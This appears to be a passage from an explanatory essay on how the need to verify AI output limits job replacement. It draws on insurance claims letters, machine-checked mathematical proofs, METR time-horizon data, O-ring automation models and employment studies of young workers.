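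For work like this, the price of AI may limit replacement more than checking its output does. Ravindran and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 generative AI will cost over $3 for each problem it resolves, more than many offshore human agents cost.

Small errors can add up, however, if the AI keeps making the same one. A £20 overcharge repeated in 100,000 letters takes £2 million from customers. A less consistent AI might make that mistake in only a few hundred of them. But an error in every letter would show up in the first one anybody checked. The second step is therefore too strict for low-stakes work, where reading a few letters a week may be enough.

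### Work that a program can check

The fourth step assumes that people have to do the checking, and mathematics provides the clearest counterexample. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second for 40 hours a week would take more than two years.

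The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A small program at Lean's core tests whether each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it, and rejects the proof if one doesn't. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof checker Lean rejects any proof with a false step, much as a loom with a stop motion halts when a thread breaks, so inconsistent output does little damage. If Claude tried a thousand approaches to proving the Riemann hypothesis and 999 failed, the failures would use up only computing time. People would still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. But these checks take about as long for 17 million lines as for 17,000,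 so the ratio of production time to checking time has no fixed limit.

A claims letter doesn't come with a precise statement of what would make it correct. The insurer could turn parts of its policy into rules, such as "pay for sudden leaks, less the excess", and a program could then check that the decision and the sum follow from the facts in the letter. The program couldn't check that the leak was sudden, so a person or another system would still have to look at the photograph on page 30. The rules might still save the supervisor a lot of time. If she had to confirm only the facts, and that took 4 minutes instead of 10, the maximum number of handlers she could replace would rise from 6 to 15.

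Another AI could check the photograph, but how much that helps depends on whether it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose that 10% of the draft letters are wrong and that each AI checker catches 80% of the errors it can detect. If every error is detectable, one checker reduces the error rate to 2%, and a second, independent one reduces it to 0.4%. But if no checker can detect a quarter of the errors, perhaps because they all misread the same clause, one checker leaves 4% of letters wrong, two leave 2.8%, and adding more can't reduce the rate below 2.5%.

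Different language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies.

That is a reason to test the AI checker. Human checkers need testing too, because automation bias makes them repeat the AI's errors. The insurer could plant letters that contain errors and compare what the AI checker misses with what the supervisor misses. If they miss different errors, the insurer should use both. If the AI catches nearly every error she catches, the insurer no longer needs her to read every letter, and the fourth step fails for that office.

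### METR's time horizons

Item-by-item checking would also matter less if AI errors became very rare. METR tracks progress with a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model would be expected to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

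Such a model may not be able to write 27 one-hour letters without a mistake. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks, because they can be split up. The insurer needs to know how often the AI gets a one-hour task right, and a 50% success rate would be far too low.

Models' time horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, gives METR's 50% and 80% horizons for GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. At that time, the best model's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes.

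| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes |

The horizon at 80% is between a fifth and a tenth of the horizon at 50%. If the same is true of the newest models, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to roughly two and a half to five hours at 80%.

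The insurer wants 98%. METR doesn't publish horizons for such high success rates because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But METR fits a curve to each model's results, which anyone can extend to 98%. For both models in the table, the curve reaches 98% at tasks of about one minute. For a model with a 27-hour horizon and a similarly shaped curve, it does so at tasks of 2 to 14 minutes. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach 98% on one-hour tasks in roughly 8 to 17 months.

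This estimate is very rough. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so the curve has the wrong shape in the range that matters here. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that uncertainty about how long people take probably makes the 80% horizons too short and the best models' 50% horizons too long. The true drop may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

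In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By the formula used earlier, its outcome consistency on those tasks was at least 0.67. If a supervisor could learn to recognise the tasks it always got right, they could leave those unchecked.

### Progress on paid work

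METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural plans. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

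That is a large improvement in 13 months, but so far it would have had a modest effect on the substitution ratio. Suppose checking a project takes a tenth as long as doing it, and the supervisor has to redo every failed project from scratch.

| Share of projects the AI gets right | Freelancers one supervisor can replace |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.9 |
| 41.3% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5 |
| 98% | 8.3 |

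At 2.5%, the supervisor would have done better without the AI. An increase to 41.3% saves her about a third of her time. The next 40 or 50 percentage points would save far more, so anyone who predicts the future of such jobs from the savings so far is likely to underestimate the change.

Tests inside companies give lower figures than METR's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how unevenly agents perform on the company's own research. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), Udinmwen reports that the agents completed without help 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks that involved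 running trained models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from such data that forecasters greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. Naam's figures imply that the horizon at 80% success was about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. For the same models, estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some tasks that employees hand over may be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But a supervisor has to deal with the work as it arrives, including vague requests.

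AI is still relatively weak at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and judgement is harder to check this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the recent acceleration in capabilities may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

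Progress in AI weakens the second and third steps the most, because fewer errors are worth looking for as they become rarer, and it affects the fourth less. If an agent does a 27-hour programming job and a person can confirm in an hour that it works, the ceiling on the ratio is 27, and it rises as the jobs get longer. A claims letter remains an hour's work however capable the AI becomes, so its ceiling doesn't rise in this way.

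### O-ring automation

Automating some of a worker's tasks can make the remaining ones more valuable. The economist Michael Kremer showed why in 1993 with his O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, one bad step can ruin the whole product, so each step is worth more when the others are reliable. The economist David Autor applied this to automation in 2015. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes his conclusion that making some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster raises the value of the human steps that remain.

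Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb develop the idea in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), adding that a worker relieved of some tasks can spend the time on the others and do them better. Suppose that deciding a claim takes three steps, and that the decision is right only if all three are. A handler who spends 20 minutes on each step gets each one right 95% of the time, so 86% of her decisions are right. If an AI takes over the first two steps and does them as well as she did, she can spend the whole hour on the third. If she then gets that step right 99% of the time, 89% of the decisions are right.

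The last task is also the hardest to automate. In a simple version of the model, the quality of a task is proportional to the time the handler spends on it, and the value of the result is the product of the three qualities. A quality of 1 is what she achieves in 20 minutes, and *q* is the quality of the AI's work.

| Tasks the AI does | Value of the result | AI quality at which this becomes the best choice |
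|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | |
| One | 1.5² × *q* = 2.25*q* | 0.44 |
| Two | 3*q*² | 0.75 |
| Three | *q*³ | 3 |

The AI can be less than half as good as the worker and still be worth giving the first task. To be worth giving the last task, it must be three times as good as she was when she spent 20 minutes on it, because by then she has the full hour for that task. This last threshold is probably lower in practice, because quality doesn't keep rising in proportion to time.

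In their model, a firm may also automate several tasks at once after a long period with little change, even if the AI improves smoothly. Demirer and colleagues predict similar jumps for a different reason. Automating a step may not be worthwhile until the AI is good enough to do the neighbouring steps too. An insurer whose staffing has barely changed since it bought AI could therefore still make large staff cuts later.

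The O-ring argument, which is sometimes used to reassure workers, assumes that the employer lets them keep the time that AI saves. The hypothetical insurer instead dismissed nine handlers, and the tenth now has 6 minutes for each letter, when the final step alone used to get 20. Her judgement has become more valuable, so she might get a raise, but she has less time to use it, and a raise for her would not help the dismissed handlers.

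### When cheaper output creates more work

The fifth step is only that one supervisor can replace a limited number of workers. The number of supervisors also depends on how much work customers want. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), Bessen points out that during the nineteenth century, power looms eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs grew because cloth became so much cheaper that people bought far more of it.

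Economists describe this with the *price elasticity of demand*, *e*, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If one supervisor does the work of *N* former workers and the price falls to 1/*N* of what it was, sales grow by a factor of *Nᵉ*. The number of jobs changes by a factor of

*Nᵉ* ÷ *N* = *N*^(*e* − 1)

With a ratio of four, half the jobs remain if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, and the number of jobs doubles if it is 1.5. Both results assume that prices fall to a quarter of their original level. They would normally fall by less, because wages are only part of the cost.

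Demand for claims letters is unlikely to grow much if they become cheaper, because the number needed depends on how often losses such as burst pipes occur. Demand for software is more likely to grow, because many companies want more programs than they can afford. But more output isn't always good for the people who receive it, as with Cigna's bulk denials.

### The training of future supervisors

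If firms want more supervisors, they will need experienced people, and experience has usually come from the junior work that AI now does. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, expertise grows when people do routine work and shrinks when they stop. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately, but the shortage of people who can check the AI's work appears years later.

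They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts help to replace themselves by recording what they know so that a company can train its AI on it. A claims supervisor does some of this whenever she corrects a letter, if the supplier uses her corrections to improve the product.

A rough calculation suggests that the industry as a whole could train enough new supervisors and still keep most of the reduction in staff. If 1,000 supervisors have replaced 10,000 handlers, 50 supervisors retire each year, and each new supervisor first needs five years of handling claims, the industry needs about 250 trainees at any time. Supervisors and trainees together then number 1,250, and each person does the work of 8 handlers on average instead of 10.

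No single insurer has much reason to pay for its share of the training, however. In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker argued that firms are reluctant to pay for skills that workers can take to a competitor. Juniors used to cover much of the cost of their training by writing ordinary letters. If an AI writes those letters for almost nothing, an insurer that trains handlers bears that cost itself, while its competitors wait to hire the people it has trained.

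Catalini and colleagues think AI itself could provide the practice. A trainee could decide hundreds of old or invented claims with known answers, and learn of each mistake within seconds. The ten handlers might have waited months for a complaint to reveal a mistake, so this could well be better training than theirs. But trainees would have to decide the claims themselves, since programmers who learned with an AI's help did worse on the quiz afterwards.

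The shortage of supervisors may never matter. Training a supervisor takes years, while the task horizons METR measures double several times a year, so AI may learn to check claims before today's supervisors retire. Insurers would then not need juniors to replace them. But if AI doesn't learn in time, an insurer that counted on it will need five years to train a replacement.

### What employment data show

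Employment has fallen among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, at least in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to compare employment in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with July 2025. They found that the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 6%, while the number of older workers there grew by 6% to 9%. In the first version of the paper, they estimated a relative decline of 13% for the young after allowing for events that affected whole firms. The losses were mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and were much smaller where AI assists them.

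In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini used the job histories of about 62 million American workers to compare firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. Within six quarters, junior employment at adopters had fallen by somewhat less than a tenth relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. The fall came mostly from hiring fewer juniors, not from dismissing more of them.

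Other researchers found that AI had little or no effect on the labor market. Martha Gimbel and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), reported that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than when computers and the internet arrived, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1%.

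These results are compatible with a decline among the young, who are a small part of any national average. In a follow-up at Anthropic, *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but tentative signs that young people were less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations. In India, the largest IT companies together added a net total of only 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year, according to figures cited by Ravindran and colleagues.

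Critics also question whether AI caused the decline. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern after leaving out technology firms, which answers part of this criticism. The firms that adopted AI in Lichtinger and Hosseini's study may have differed from other firms in ways that would have reduced junior hiring anyway. These studies also mostly cover models far weaker than those of late 2026.

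Even if AI did cause the decline in junior workers, the data can't show how much the need for checking limits replacement. Firms that needed experienced people to check AI output would employ fewer juniors and a steady number of seniors, but so would firms that checked nothing, if AI could do junior tasks and not yet senior ones. Payroll records include a worker's age, job and pay, but not whether a senior adjuster spent the day reading AI drafts, how many she rejected or how many wrong ones she missed.

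Headcounts can also give a misleading ratio of workers replaced to supervisors. If a firm goes from ten claims handlers to four, the need for checking may have prevented further cuts, or the firm may have kept three people because it couldn't dismiss them quickly. If it goes from ten to one, the supervisor may be checking very efficiently or hardly at all. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare two similar claims offices that use the same AI, with staff in only one required to open the file for every letter. They would also have to re-examine a sample of letters from both, because the office with fewer staff might be sending out more mistakes.
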